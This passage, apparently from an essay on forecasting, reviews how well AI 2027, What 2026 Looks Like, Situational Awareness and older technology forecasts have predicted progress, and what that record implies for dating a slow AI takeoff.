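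A scenario about robots needs an estimate of how many robots there will be. Kott and Perconti's graders would count a forecast of humanoid robots as correct if four of them worked in a laboratory, but four robots would not build factories, replace soldiers or fund a citizen's dividend.

### How AI 2027 and its predecessor have done

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and dealt mainly with chatbots and the companies building them. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who did not check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. He thought AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a strong AI player in 2022. Alexander is giving an impression,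 and he helped write the sequel, AI 2027.

That sequel has been tested more formally. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions with what had happened. They scored the pace of progress on each, with 1 meaning as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They then averaged the scores within and across categories, and concluded that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

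The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual results were mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025, but the best score rose only from 72 to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. They had also imagined one company leading its American rivals by 3 to 9 months, but the real lead was more like 0 to 2 months.

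Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected the best score on the same software test to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They also expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, so their choices of method could have biased the result. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, so the method they preferred made them look worse. They also had to choose a baseline for the length of coding task that AI could complete reliably. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace their model had predicted, but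 at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published. They disclosed both figures, which differed because the graph contained an error.

One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* said his own rough estimate would have been 75 to 80 percent, but he thought the paper's estimate was fair. Another reader, commenting on the copy on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

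*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside assessment of a similar forecast, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It checks eight major predictions against evidence from mid-2026 and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. Their survival matters for a slow takeoff because a state with a covert project could start from a model that anyone can download.

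In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because their starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that they had made that estimate before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. But in November METR found a doubling at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, which suggests that this prediction may be about on schedule after all, at least at that company.

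None of the results that Lifland and Kokotajlo discuss concerns robots, human enhancement or lie detectors. The closest to weapons are results on AI's growing skill at hacking and at helping people make bioweapons. The scenario's robots and new weapons arrive later, so their absence is not a flaw in the grading. But a good score on revenue and benchmarks is weak evidence that the same writers can predict a robot economy. The measure also would not suit some of these technologies. It assumes that events follow the predicted path at some speed, so it cannot assign a pace to a lie detector that nobody ever invents.

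### What the record implies for a slow takeoff

Forecasts of AI, like older forecasts, are weaker when they go beyond steady trends. According to a review by Alexander, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, those rates produce gains of 3.7 times and 243 times. Cotra had called the estimate of algorithmic progress the least certain part of the forecast, and had based it largely on a study of an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

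Albright's explanation implies that some of these technologies are easier to forecast than others. Brain mapping has a long record of falling costs, which can be used to forecast when a human brain map will become affordable. Robot prices are falling and production is growing, but neither trend shows when a robot will be able to wire a house. Human lie detectors and adult enhancement have no useful trend.

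Gordon and Helmer give a rough guide to how much experts disagree about such dates. If the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two thirds of *x* to five thirds of *x*. If the median forecast in 2026 for an invention were 2040, the middle half would run from 2035 to 2049, and a quarter of the experts would expect it after 2049. In 1964, even the range given by the middle half was often wrong.

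All these forecasts come from a time when people did the research, and AI may change that. Suppose an invention needs between 20 and 60 years of research at today's pace, so it would not be ready within ten years. If AI makes research ten times faster, the work takes between 2 and 6 years. It then finishes within ten years even on the longest estimate, so the forecaster's ignorance about the invention hardly matters. If AI makes research three times faster, the work takes between about 7 and 20 years and may or may not finish in time. The forecaster therefore has to predict the speed-up, which is also hard, and add time for any trials or construction.

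Cheap AI researchers might also give other fields the conditions that made computing predictable. In Albright's loop, falling costs brought more people into innovation. If the price of a capable AI biologist fell every year, biology might improve as steadily as chips have, at least where progress depends on thinking and on experiments that robots can run.

AI would do less to fulfil forecasts that failed for reasons other than slow technical progress. In 1962, American engineers blasted a huge crater in the Nevada desert to show that nuclear explosives could dig canals and harbours. It worked, but it spread radioactive fallout, and the government eventually gave up the idea. Faster research would not have made people want canals dug this way. Germline engineering could meet similar resistance even if AI solved every technical problem.

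Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so it would be a mistake to respond to this record by making every date in a scenario later. Those forecasters also didn't have to allow for machines that do research, which could make events happen sooner.
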